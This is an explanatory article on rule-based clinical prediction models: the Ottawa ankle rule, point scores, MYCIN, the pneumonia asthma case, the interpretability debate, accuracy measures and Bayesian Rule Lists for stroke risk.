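# Rule-based models in medicine: why clinicians and regulators want them, and how they are validated

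## What is a rule-based clinical model?

A rule-based clinical model is a prediction model that a clinician can read and apply by hand. It uses a few if-then conditions, or a short sum of points, to turn facts about a patient into a risk or a class such as "low risk of stroke". Doctors use these models to judge whether a patient has a condition now (diagnosis), to predict what will probably happen later (prognosis) and to sort patients by urgency (triage). Emergency departments have used some of them for decades. Researchers now also use algorithms to derive them from patient records, as an alternative to larger machine-learning models that nobody can follow by eye.

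### The Ottawa ankle rule

Ankle injuries make up as many as 5% of visits to emergency departments, and fewer than 15% of the X-rays show a fracture, according to *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 audit. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, add that doctors used to order many of these X-rays while thinking a fracture highly unlikely. The Ottawa ankle rule gives them grounds for not ordering one. It applies to patients with pain around the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle. The doctor orders an X-ray if any one of these holds:

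- The bone is tender along the last six centimetres of the back edge of the fibula (the outer bone of the lower leg), or over the outer knob.
- The bone is tender in the matching places on the inner side, along the tibia.
- The patient could not bear weight straight after the injury and cannot take four steps in the department.

A hypothetical 34-year-old patient rolled her ankle an hour ago. The pain is around the outer knob of the ankle, so the rule applies. The doctor presses up the back edge of the fibula and over the knob. The flesh in front is sore, but the bone is not, and the inner side does not hurt either. She limped to a taxi after the fall and can limp four steps now. None of the rule's conditions for an X-ray is met, so she goes home without one. If the bone had hurt in any of those places, the doctor would have ordered an X-ray regardless of the other findings.

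In a rule this short, a small change in wording can change who gets an X-ray. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) gives the last condition as failure to bear weight straight after the injury *or* in the department. A patient who could not bear weight straight after the injury but later walks into the hospital gets an X-ray under that wording, but may not under the wording above.

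Researchers developed the rule from patient data. For *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), doctors at two university hospitals tried an earlier version on 1,032 adults. The researchers refined it using 20 recorded findings, and the doctors then tried the refined rule on 453 more patients. It caught all 50 ankle fractures in that second group, but with so few fractures, the result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 93%. The researchers also checked, in 116 patients, how far doctors agreed when they applied the earlier version. For the ankle, agreement was 0.56 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a rule that anyone can read may still give different results when different doctors apply it, because each doctor has to judge by touch whether a bone is tender.

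Advocates of such rules often make three claims without separating them: that a clinician can read the model, that it is accurate for the patients at hand, and that using it improves care. Anyone can check the first claim for the ankle rule by reading the rule. The 1993 figures are evidence of its accuracy at two hospitals. They don't establish that using it improves care, because the researchers' estimate that doctors could order a third fewer X-rays assumes that doctors will follow the rule. Cowley and colleagues do cite later work in which the number of X-rays fell.

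### Lists, sets, trees and scores

Cowley and colleagues found a dozen terms that authors use interchangeably with "clinical prediction rule", among them "prognostic model", "risk index" and "scoring tool". A substantive difference among these models is that some give a probability and leave the decision to the doctor, while others tie the result to an action, as the ankle rule does. To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the risk above which to act. "Clinical decision rule" is the natural name for a short rule or score, derived from patient data, that informs a specific decision such as whether to order a scan.

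Nausea after surgery is a good example for showing the main forms of rule-based model, because one published model predicts it from only four yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is a woman, has had this nausea or motion sickness before, is a non-smoker, and will get opioid painkillers after the operation. For a woman who gets carsick, smokes, and will need opioids, three of the four answers are yes.

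A rule list is an ordered series of if-then-else rules in which the first rule that fits gives the prediction. Here is an invented one:

1. If the patient is a man and smokes, the risk is low.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is a woman and will get opioids, the risk is high.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had this nausea or motion sickness before, the risk is medium.

Anyone who matches none of the rules is low risk. The woman smokes but is not a man, so rule 1 does not apply to her. Rule 2 does, so her risk is "high". The model stops at the first rule that matches, so it does not use rule 3, which also describes her.

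A rule set has the same three rules but no order, so rules 2 and 3 both apply to the patient. Because they give different answers, a rule set needs a stated way to combine them, such as a vote or taking the highest risk. A decision tree branches on one question at a time, and each patient follows a single path from the first question to an end point. Each path can be written as an if-then rule. The ankle rule is simpler than any of these because every condition leads to the same X-ray, so the order makes no difference.

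A scoring system adds small whole-number points for each finding and reads the risk off the total. The points usually start life as the weights in a statistical formula. Cowley and colleagues reproduce the one for nausea:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −2.28 + 1.27 (woman) + 0.65 (earlier nausea or motion sickness) + 0.72 (non-smoker) + 0.78 (opioids)

Each item in brackets counts as 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if not. (The paper omits the minus sign before 2.28, which would give a patient with none of the four findings a 91% risk instead of 9%.) For the carsick smoker, s is −2.28 + 1.27 + 0.65 + 0.78 = 0.42, and the risk is 60%.

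Few people would work that out at a bedside. Dividing every weight by the smallest and rounding gives an illustrative score: 2 points for being a woman and 1 for each of the other findings. She scores 4. The full formula supplies the risks that go with each total:

| Points | Risk of nausea |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 16–18% |
| 2 | 27–31% |
| 3 | 41–47% |
| 4 | 59–62% |
| 5 | 76% |

The ranges show that rounding loses little precision in this case. The three-rule list is much less precise, because it puts every woman who will get opioids into one class, although by the formula their risks run from 44% to 76%. The weights still matter. Cowley and colleagues advise against examining risk factors one at a time and then adding them up with arbitrary weights, since findings that tend to occur together may then count twice.

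### Rules from experts and rules from data

Babylonian scribes had catalogued if-then rules pairing symptoms with outcomes by about 650 BC, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of a 1984 book by MYCIN's developers. MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics. Infectious disease specialists stated the rules, programmers encoded them, and the program chained them together, so that the conclusion of one rule could serve as a condition in the next.

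In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists rated prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases without knowing their source. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. Ten cases are few, but MYCIN did at least as well on them as the faculty did on average. Even so, no hospital ever used it routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that a consultation could take half an hour or more, and that the doctor had to retype laboratory results that were already on other computers. The team stopped work on MYCIN's medical knowledge in 1978, and new antibiotics soon put it out of date.

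In a model learned from data, the conditions and cut-offs come from records of patients whose outcomes are known. Experts still usually choose the candidate findings and define the outcome. For the ankle rule, the researchers started with 20 findings and used recursive partitioning, a method that repeatedly splits patients into groups whose members have increasingly similar outcomes.

*Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that MYCIN's rules put definitions, causes, statistical correlations and even chance associations at one hospital into the same form. A doctor can therefore follow a rule perfectly and still not know why it holds, or whether it would hold elsewhere. Rules that an algorithm has found in patient records have the same limitation.

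### Readable models and explained ones

A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for its user to follow how it gets from input to output. A black-box model is one the user cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps its workings secret. The same type of model can be either. For example, a doctor in the middle of a shift can follow a decision tree with five questions but not one with five hundred.

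Researchers often try to make up for a black box with a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of a prediction that a second method produces afterwards. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on 1,189 heart-disease records, using a random forest, a model that pools the output of many decision trees. They explain one patient's prediction with SHAP, a popular method that divides the difference between that patient's predicted risk and the average among the patient's findings. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised it by 0.14, and the other findings brought the total to 0.19 below average.

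A tool like SHAP gives the doctor some idea of which findings moved a random forest's prediction, but it does not let the doctor rerun the prediction or work out what the forest would give if the patient's heart rate were higher. The nausea score needs no such explanation, because 2 + 1 + 1 is the whole calculation. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend tools like SHAP but warn that the values reflect associations, not causes, and can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are presumably the patients for whom a doctor would most want an explanation.

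Rules need facts that somebody can list, such as the age, cholesterol and type of chest pain in the heart records. Those records store the heart tracing as a coded finding ("flat", "downsloping") and not as a waveform. No clinician could check a rule's condition about the brightness of a single pixel in a chest X-ray, because the pixel means nothing by itself. A rule can instead use a radiologist's finding of "fracture seen". Rule-based models therefore suit diagnosis, prognosis and triage from listed findings, while raw images and waveforms require other kinds of model.

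### How to measure accuracy

The usual measures all come from comparing a model's predictions with what turned out to be true. The figures in this table are invented. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and a rule flags some patients and clears the rest.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Cleared | 5 | 405 | 410 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the rule flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it clears, here 405 of 900, or 45%. Both are calculated from patients already known to be ill or well. The doctor knows only the rule's result, so the useful figure is the predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 95 of 590, or 16%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are well, here 405 of 410, or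 99%.

A flag from this rule raises the chance of illness only from 10% to 16%, so five in six flagged patients are well even though the rule is 95% sensitive. A clearance lowers the chance to about 1%, so the rule is mainly useful for ruling the illness out. Predictive values also depend on how common the illness is. If 300 of the 1,000 patients were ill and the rule kept the same sensitivity and specificity, 43% of flagged patients would be ill.

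Discrimination is how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. The standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.70 in the table.

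Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the rule's predicted risks were 16% for flagged patients and 1% for cleared ones, it would be well calibrated, because those are about the rates in the table. If the predicted risk for flagged patients were 40% instead, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but doctors would be basing treatment on a risk more than twice the observed rate. Cowley and colleagues note that researchers can correct poor calibration without harming discrimination, whereas a model that cannot distinguish ill patients from well ones has little use.

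The way a rule joins its conditions largely determines its errors. *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a 2025 study of 144 children, reports the accuracy of each condition alone. Inability to walk four steps had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77%. Tenderness over the bony knob on the outer side of the ankle had 72% and 74%, and tenderness over the inner knob had 10% and 93%. When these conditions and tenderness on the outer edge of the foot were joined by "or", the rule caught every fracture, but its specificity fell to 55%. Each condition added with "or" can only increase the number of patients flagged, with or without fractures, while each one added with "and" can only reduce it.

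That trade is sensible for a rule meant to spare people an X-ray, provided its sensitivity is close to 100%. Reviewers do not fully agree that it is. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures* (2003) pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients and reported a sensitivity of almost 100% with modest specificity. Gomes and colleagues pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. They attribute the lower sensitivity largely to three studies. Sensitivity ranged from 59% to 100% across the 15 studies, so the pooled 91% is a poor guide to how the rule will perform in any particular emergency department.

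## Why do some doctors and researchers insist on models they can read?

Researchers can measure the sensitivity, AUC and calibration of any model, including one that nobody can follow. People who insist on readable models think a model can do well on all these measures and still be dangerous to use. Their standard example is a 1990s study of pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

A team based at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), they trained eight kinds of model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia, 9,847 for training and the other 4,352 for testing. About 11% of the patients died.

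One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches records for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of the kind of rule it produces: if systolic blood pressure is below 60, the patient is high risk. Doctors would agree with that rule. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, the program also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project.

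Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, although doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and that care brought their death rate below the average. None of the 46 findings given to the models recorded treatment, so the models could not separate the danger of the illness from the benefit of the care. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

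Cooper and colleagues (1997) explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails here. They needed it because their records covered only inpatients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have provided the ideal data, but they rejected this as unethical.

The rule affected which model the team was willing to use. They chose logistic regression, a weighted sum like the nausea formula, even though its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural networks. Logistic regression also gave asthmatics a lower risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers could also have corrected the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about errors they did not know of. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical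 example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive care and so look safe to send home.

Choosing a readable model may not have meant losing much accuracy. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives the same two AUCs to three decimal places, as 0.851 for the rule learner and 0.863 for the best network, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

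As an argument for readable models, the case runs like this:

1. Patient records contain patterns that are real but would mislead anyone who used them to choose treatment.
2. Test patients from the same hospitals show the same patterns, so a good test result does not expose them.
3. An expert who can read the model can find some of these patterns and remove them.
4. Therefore an expert should read a model before anyone uses it on patients.

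In a set of lecture slides, Caruana (2017) argues that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, is not safe to deploy until a human expert can understand and edit it.

The pneumonia study is good evidence for the first two premises. The third is weaker than it looks, because the original team missed other problems in the data. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the records of the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up separate risk curves for each finding and for a few pairs of findings. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve revealed a fault in the records. No patient had a recorded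 rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

The team's six rule sets in the 1997 paper contained between 90 and 427 rules each, far too many for a doctor to apply by hand. But a reviewer could still read the rules one at a time in an afternoon, which was enough to find the asthma rule. A model can therefore be too long to use at a bedside and still be readable enough to check in advance.

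In Caruana and colleagues' account, the rule learner and the logistic regression both learned the pattern, and the team inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. Later accounts often get this slightly wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, present it as a mistake made by a black-box model. Being readable did not prevent a model from making the error, but it allowed people to notice it.

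*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of review improves a model. The model predicts whether a child in intensive care will successfully come off the ventilator twelve hours later. An algorithm chose 46 rules from one unit's records. In a survey that took a median of 20 minutes, 25 clinicians judged whether the patients described by each rule had a better or worse chance of success than average. The researchers then dropped the rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed most, giving extra weight to rules where the clinicians agreed with one another.

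Dropping three rules raised the AUC at a second unit from 0.791 to 0.799 and barely changed it at the first. Digitale and colleagues think gains this small are unlikely to matter clinically, and dropping three gave the best result of the several cut-offs they tried. They found no major fault in the data. The review took little effort and did no harm, but there was no problem as serious as the asthma rule to catch, so it is a weak test of the argument.

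The rule on which the clinicians and the training data disagreed most shows how hard rules can be to judge. It covered lightly sedated children who had been on the ventilator for only twelve hours. In the training data, none of them came off successfully in the next twelve, but the clinicians rated their chances as better than average. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misunderstood the twelve hours. But the success rate for such children was 20% among the patients held back for testing and 40% at the second unit, so the zero in the training data was misleading too.

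### Why not explain the black box instead?

The Pittsburgh team could have kept a neural network and used a second method to find out what it relied on. Such methods hardly existed then, but they are common now. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they are a poor substitute for a model that people can read. The core of the argument is short:

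1. If an explanation matched the black box for every patient, it would itself be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box.
2. So an explanation of a black box that people do need must differ from it for some patients.
3. The user does not know which patients those are.
4. Therefore the user cannot rely on the explanation for the patient at hand, or trust the black box because of it.

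Suppose a neural network rates asthmatics of any age as low risk, and a second method summarizes the network as "high risk if over 70 or if blood pressure is very low". The summary matches the network's output for 95% of patients. Most of the rest are asthmatics over 70, who would be sent home because the network rates them as low risk. A reviewer who reads only the summary will find it medically sensible and approve the network, missing its error on the very patients the review should have protected.

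Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that the program depended on race. Rudin replies that the program may depend only on facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, but they can look nearly the same whether the prediction is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

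The numbered argument works best against explanations that are simplified copies of a model. It applies less well to SHAP, the method from the heart-disease example, because SHAP's figures always fit the model's prediction for the patient. SHAP's problem is more like that of heat maps, which also leave out too much. Rudin would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

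The third premise is also a matter of degree, since a developer can measure how often an explanation and a model disagree, and for which groups of patients. An explanation too unreliable to justify one patient's treatment may still help a developer find faults. Rudin concedes a similar point when she cites researchers who noticed that their network for reading chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines. She says that even an explained black box would have revealed this.

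Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate a readable model is on the same problem. Both proposals depend on good readable models being available, and Rudin believes they usually are when the records consist of meaningful findings.

### What a doctor can do with a rule in hand

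The remaining arguments are about the doctor who uses the model, and they mostly favour short rules over long ones.

No model includes every relevant fact, and a doctor can allow for a missing fact only if she knows it is missing. A readable model makes the omission obvious. The ankle rule, for example, relies heavily on tenderness, so a doctor who knows this will not trust it for a patient whose diabetes has dulled the feeling in her feet. With a black box, the doctor may adjust for a fact that the model already includes, or fail to adjust for one that it omits. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current charge is, and suspects that many judges do not know this. Still, knowing that a fact is missing does not tell a doctor how far to adjust the result, and she can adjust too much.

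Short rules also give staff fewer chances to make typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, at random, the chance of at least one error on a form that long is about 73%. For the four-item nausea score it is 4%. Each error matters more in a short score, since wrongly entering "woman" changes the total by two points out of five. But a doctor who has the patient in front of her and can see where the points came from is likely to catch it. This argument is somewhat weaker when software takes the entries directly from the hospital's records, because errors then come from the records themselves, as with the heart rates stored as zero.

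Doctors also have to justify their decisions to patients, and sometimes to colleagues or a court. If a decision rests on a model, the justification has to include the model's reasons, and with a black box the doctor does not have them. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that this problem will grow as AI improves. If AI systems become more accurate than doctors, they argue, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow them, and will then be passing on verdicts they cannot discuss with the patient. Patients also need the model's reasons to contest a verdict. If a scoring system wrongly counts a patient as a smoker, she can point out the error and ask for a new total. Rudin adds that a company selling a secret model profits from it but does not necessarily suffer the consequences of a wrong prediction.

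Finally, doctors can use a short rule without a computer. One of the Pittsburgh team's original aims, according to Ambrosino and colleagues, was a model with a few key findings that a doctor could work out on paper. The rule learner did not provide one, and the closest model in the 1997 comparison was a logistic regression with nine findings and ten numbers. Even then, Cooper and colleagues expected the need for paper tools to decline as hospitals computerised. In well-equipped hospitals, being usable without a computer is now the weakest argument for readable models, though it still matters where the computer is slow, down or in another room.

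### The case for testing instead of reading

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never demanded this much understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Both were reasonable treatments because they helped. Doctors have also done great harm by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too, since an experienced doctor may be unable to say why one patient looks sicker than another. London concludes that doctors should judge a model by its accuracy in careful testing. If a black box is more accurate, choosing the readable model means accepting avoidable deaths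 and missed diagnoses for the sake of an explanation.

This objection is that understanding a model is unnecessary, so it applies to readable models as well as to post-hoc explanations. But it is no reason to avoid a readable model that is equally accurate, so it counts only against people who would give up accuracy for readability.

The best reply to London is that most models don't meet the standard his comparison sets. A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who do not. The usual test of a prediction model compares its predictions with old records, and the pneumonia networks passed that test with the best scores of any model. A trial of using the model would have exposed the asthma problem. Cooper and colleagues proposed one in 1997, in which some clinicians, chosen at random, would get the model's advice and others would not. If a black box did well in such a trial,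 the case for using it would be like the case for using aspirin. Models also differ from drugs in that their inputs can change when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, whereas a tablet contains the same drug in every hospital.

Defenders of black boxes can also point out that no model in the pneumonia study was wrong, because asthmatics did have a lower risk of death under the care they received. The mistake would have been to use a prediction about patients in hospital to decide who should be admitted. Thinking about the decision before building the model helps to avoid this mistake, but it was not enough here. The team had written down the assumption that risk in hospital would carry over to home, but they had no way to know which patients broke it. The asthma rule revealed one such group.

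Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods cannot show whether an individual decision is sound, and that doctors and patients should look to thorough validation for reassurance. They agree with Rudin about the limits of explanations, but they want to test the black box properly, whereas Rudin wants to replace it. The choice between the two depends largely on whether a readable model of similar accuracy exists for the task. A short list of rules usually cannot replace a network that takes raw images as input, so their advice is hard to fault there. Rudin's is a real option when the input is a table of ages and blood tests.

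Their criticism applies mainly to post-hoc explanations, since a readable model's explanation always matches how it reached its result. A milder version also applies to readable models. When the ankle rule misses a fracture, the doctor can see exactly how it reached the wrong result, but only testing shows how often this happens.

McCoy and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that evidence-based medicine does not need explainability. Evidence-based medicine ranks a well-run trial above reasoning about mechanisms, so a model that has done well in trials has the kind of support doctors are supposed to want, whether or not anyone can explain it. Like London's, this objection applies to readable models too.

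It is persuasive about what counts as sufficient evidence. But a trial gives an average, which can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a trial has 2,000 pneumonia patients in each arm, including 100 asthmatics, and using the model doubles the asthmatics' deaths from 8 to 16. If 212 other patients die in each arm, the totals are 220 and 228, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers could report asthmatics separately, but only if somebody thought of asthma, and reading the model is one way to think of it. Reading the model is also much faster than running a trial, so it makes sense as a first check even for people who would never accept it as sufficient evidence.

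Defenders of readable models also answer all three objections by arguing that a prediction helps a patient only through what the doctor does with it. A slightly less accurate model that doctors use well could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or follow blindly. This is possible, but it depends on how doctors behave, so only experiments with doctors can support it.

### A pattern that anyone can read is still not a cause

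The strongest objection to both sides is that seeing a pattern does not reveal its cause. The conditions of a rule describe associations, just as SHAP values do. The rule "asthma lowers risk" was easy to read, but people needed medical knowledge from outside the model, about how dangerous asthma is and how hospitals treat it, to recognize the problem. Caruana and colleagues say that their readable model is not causal and that human experts have to work out the reasons behind the patterns it finds.

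This limits how much reassurance a review can give. The asthma rule stood out because it was absurd, but a misleading rule that agreed with medical opinion would not, and a reviewer might even take it as a sign that the model was sound. The 1990s team missed the chronic lung disease pattern, which was nearly as odd as the asthma one, even though their rule sets used at least 35 of the 46 findings.

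Readability may encourage people to mistake correlation for causation, because an if-then rule looks like a statement about causes. In the 2015 model, patients with no recorded result for blood urea, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The missing result can therefore help predict risk, but cancelling blood tests would not protect patients. The error is obvious in this case, but it is easier to make when the rule involves a drug or a procedure.

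Repairing a model has a similar problem. Once the Pittsburgh team knew about the asthma pattern, they could set the weight on asthma to zero or make it positive. But the records contained no asthmatics whom doctors had treated at home, so the size of a positive weight had to come from expert opinion. The corrected model is probably safer than the original, but for asthmatics it is no longer learned from data.

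The ventilator study has the same weakness. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to take a child off the ventilator, not whether the child could have managed without it sooner. Twenty-five specialists read all 46 rules, but their review could not remove this weakness. To find out whether a child could have come off earlier, researchers would have to compare children whose doctors removed the tube early with similar children whose doctors waited.

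## How are short rules learned from patient records?

Learning a short rule is a search problem. An algorithm has to pick a few conditions from thousands of facts in the records, decide how to combine them, and decide when to stop adding more. There are far too many combinations to try one by one, and learning methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying them all.

### Choosing one condition at a time

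The simplest shortcut is recursive partitioning, the method behind the ankle rule. It tries every available condition, keeps the one that best separates ill patients from well ones, then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. Computer scientists call such a method greedy because it takes the best-looking step each time without revising earlier choices. It is fast, but it can miss a short rule whose conditions are useful only in combination.

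Take an invented set of 400 transplant patients. The body rejects the organ whenever the donor and the recipient differ on a certain blood marker, and never otherwise. Each of the four combinations of donor and recipient has 100 patients. A list of two rules describes this perfectly:

1. If the recipient has the marker and the donor does not, the body will reject the organ.
2. Otherwise, if the donor has the marker and the recipient does not, the body will reject the organ.

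Suppose patients reject a transplant if, and only if, exactly one of the donor and recipient carries a certain marker. A greedy algorithm that tests the recipient's marker alone finds a rejection rate of 50% with it and 50% without it. The donor's marker looks just as useless. If the rate happens to be 53% in patients over 60 and 47% in younger ones, the algorithm splits on age instead, and the same problem recurs in each age group.

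Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to show that greedy programs can miss a simple set of rules. The task was to tell from a finished board whether X had won. X can win in eight ways, so eight rules with three conditions each are enough. Two standard greedy programs, CART and C5.0, classified 90% and 94% of new boards correctly, although a tree could have represented the perfect answer. The researchers' own method found all eight winning lines in every round of testing, but they had given it a strong hint by setting it to expect about eight rules with three conditions each.

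### Bayesian Rule Lists

Letham and colleagues developed Bayesian Rule Lists to predict stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes clots more likely. They used insurance claims from Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, and included every patient with a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records on either side of it. Of these 12,586 patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke in the year after the diagnosis. For each patient, the researchers noted age, sex and which of 4,146 drugs and conditions appeared in the records from before the diagnosis.

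The method begins by searching the records for candidate conditions for the rules. A candidate is a single fact, such as "diabetes", or a pair, such as "diabetes and over 60", that enough patients share. Drugs and medical conditions alone make about 8.6 million possible pairs, but the algorithm can skip most of them, because if too few patients have a certain diagnosis, too few have it together with anything else. About 2,200 candidates remained.

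The researchers set the minimum share at 10%. This cannot mean 10% of all patients, because the interval around the risk for the final list's first rule implies that the rule covers only about 370 people. They probably mined the stroke patients separately. Letham, Rudin and colleagues did so explicitly in an earlier version of the work, *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, to avoid losing conditions that are rare overall but common among people who have strokes.

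Next, the method scores lists built from these candidates by multiplying two numbers, the prior and the likelihood. The prior is how plausible a list is before anyone looks at the outcomes, and the researchers used it to favour short lists. They set the expected length to three rules, so the probability that a list has m rules is proportional to 3^m / m!. Lists of three rules together get 22% of the probability, and lists of six get 5%. Each rule has a two-in-three chance of being a single fact and a one-in-three chance of being a pair, and all candidates of the same size are equally likely. There are vastly more possible lists of six rules than of three, so any particular long list has a tiny prior and must fit the records much better to score as high as a short one.

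The likelihood measures that fit. The list sorts patients into groups, one for each rule plus one for everybody left over. If a group has n patients and s of them had strokes, it contributes

s! × (n − s)! / (n + 1)!

and the likelihood is the product over all the groups. The formula rewards groups in which nearly everyone had the same outcome. Suppose there are ten patients and five had strokes. With no rules at all, the likelihood is 1/2,772. A rule that puts the five stroke patients in one group and the other five in another raises it to 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, which is 77 times higher. A useless rule, which separates off four patients of whom two had strokes, lowers it to 1/4,200. So a useless rule counts against a list even before the prior does.

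If s of the n patients in a group had a stroke, the group's estimated risk is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This is close to the observed rate in a large group but closer to 50% in a small one. Five strokes in five patients would give 86% rather than 100%.

Finally, the method searches for lists with high scores. There are about 10^20 ways to choose and order six rules from 2,200 candidates, so the method samples lists instead of scoring them all. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes a small random change: adding, removing, or moving a rule. It tends to accept changes that raise the score. It sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, but is less likely to accept larger drops. This lets it undo a bad early choice, which a greedy algorithm cannot do. Letham and colleagues ran three searches from different random lists, each for 50,000 steps or more, until all three were finding lists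 with similar scores.

They worked out the average length of the sampled lists and the average size of their rules, then chose the highest-scoring list close to both averages. They did not take the highest-scoring list overall because the prior can make that one too short.

### The stroke list

This is one of the lists they published. As in any rule list, the first line that fits the patient gives the risk.

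| | Condition | Stroke within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder (indicating an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| 3 | Earlier "mini-stroke" | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| 4 | Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| 5 | Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
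| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Doctors already had a score for this purpose, CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot. Both models rely heavily on earlier strokes, but they can rank other patients in opposite orders. A 65-year-old with heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes scores 3 on CHADS2, but the list puts him in its lowest-risk group, at 4.6%. A 72-year-old with none of these conditions scores 0, but the list puts her risk at 8.7%. The list does not use heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes at all, and because doctors can see this, they can object if they think it should.

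Letham and colleagues compared the two using cross-validation. They divided the patients into five parts, learned a list from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The lists had an average AUC of 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS2 and 0.677 for CHA2DS2-VASc, a newer version with three more risk factors. The two greedy tree programs had an AUC of 0.704, so in this case the greedy shortcut did worse than CHADS2, which researchers had put together largely by judgement.

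Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised the AUC to 0.775, about the same as a random forest's, but nobody could follow an average of thousands of lists.

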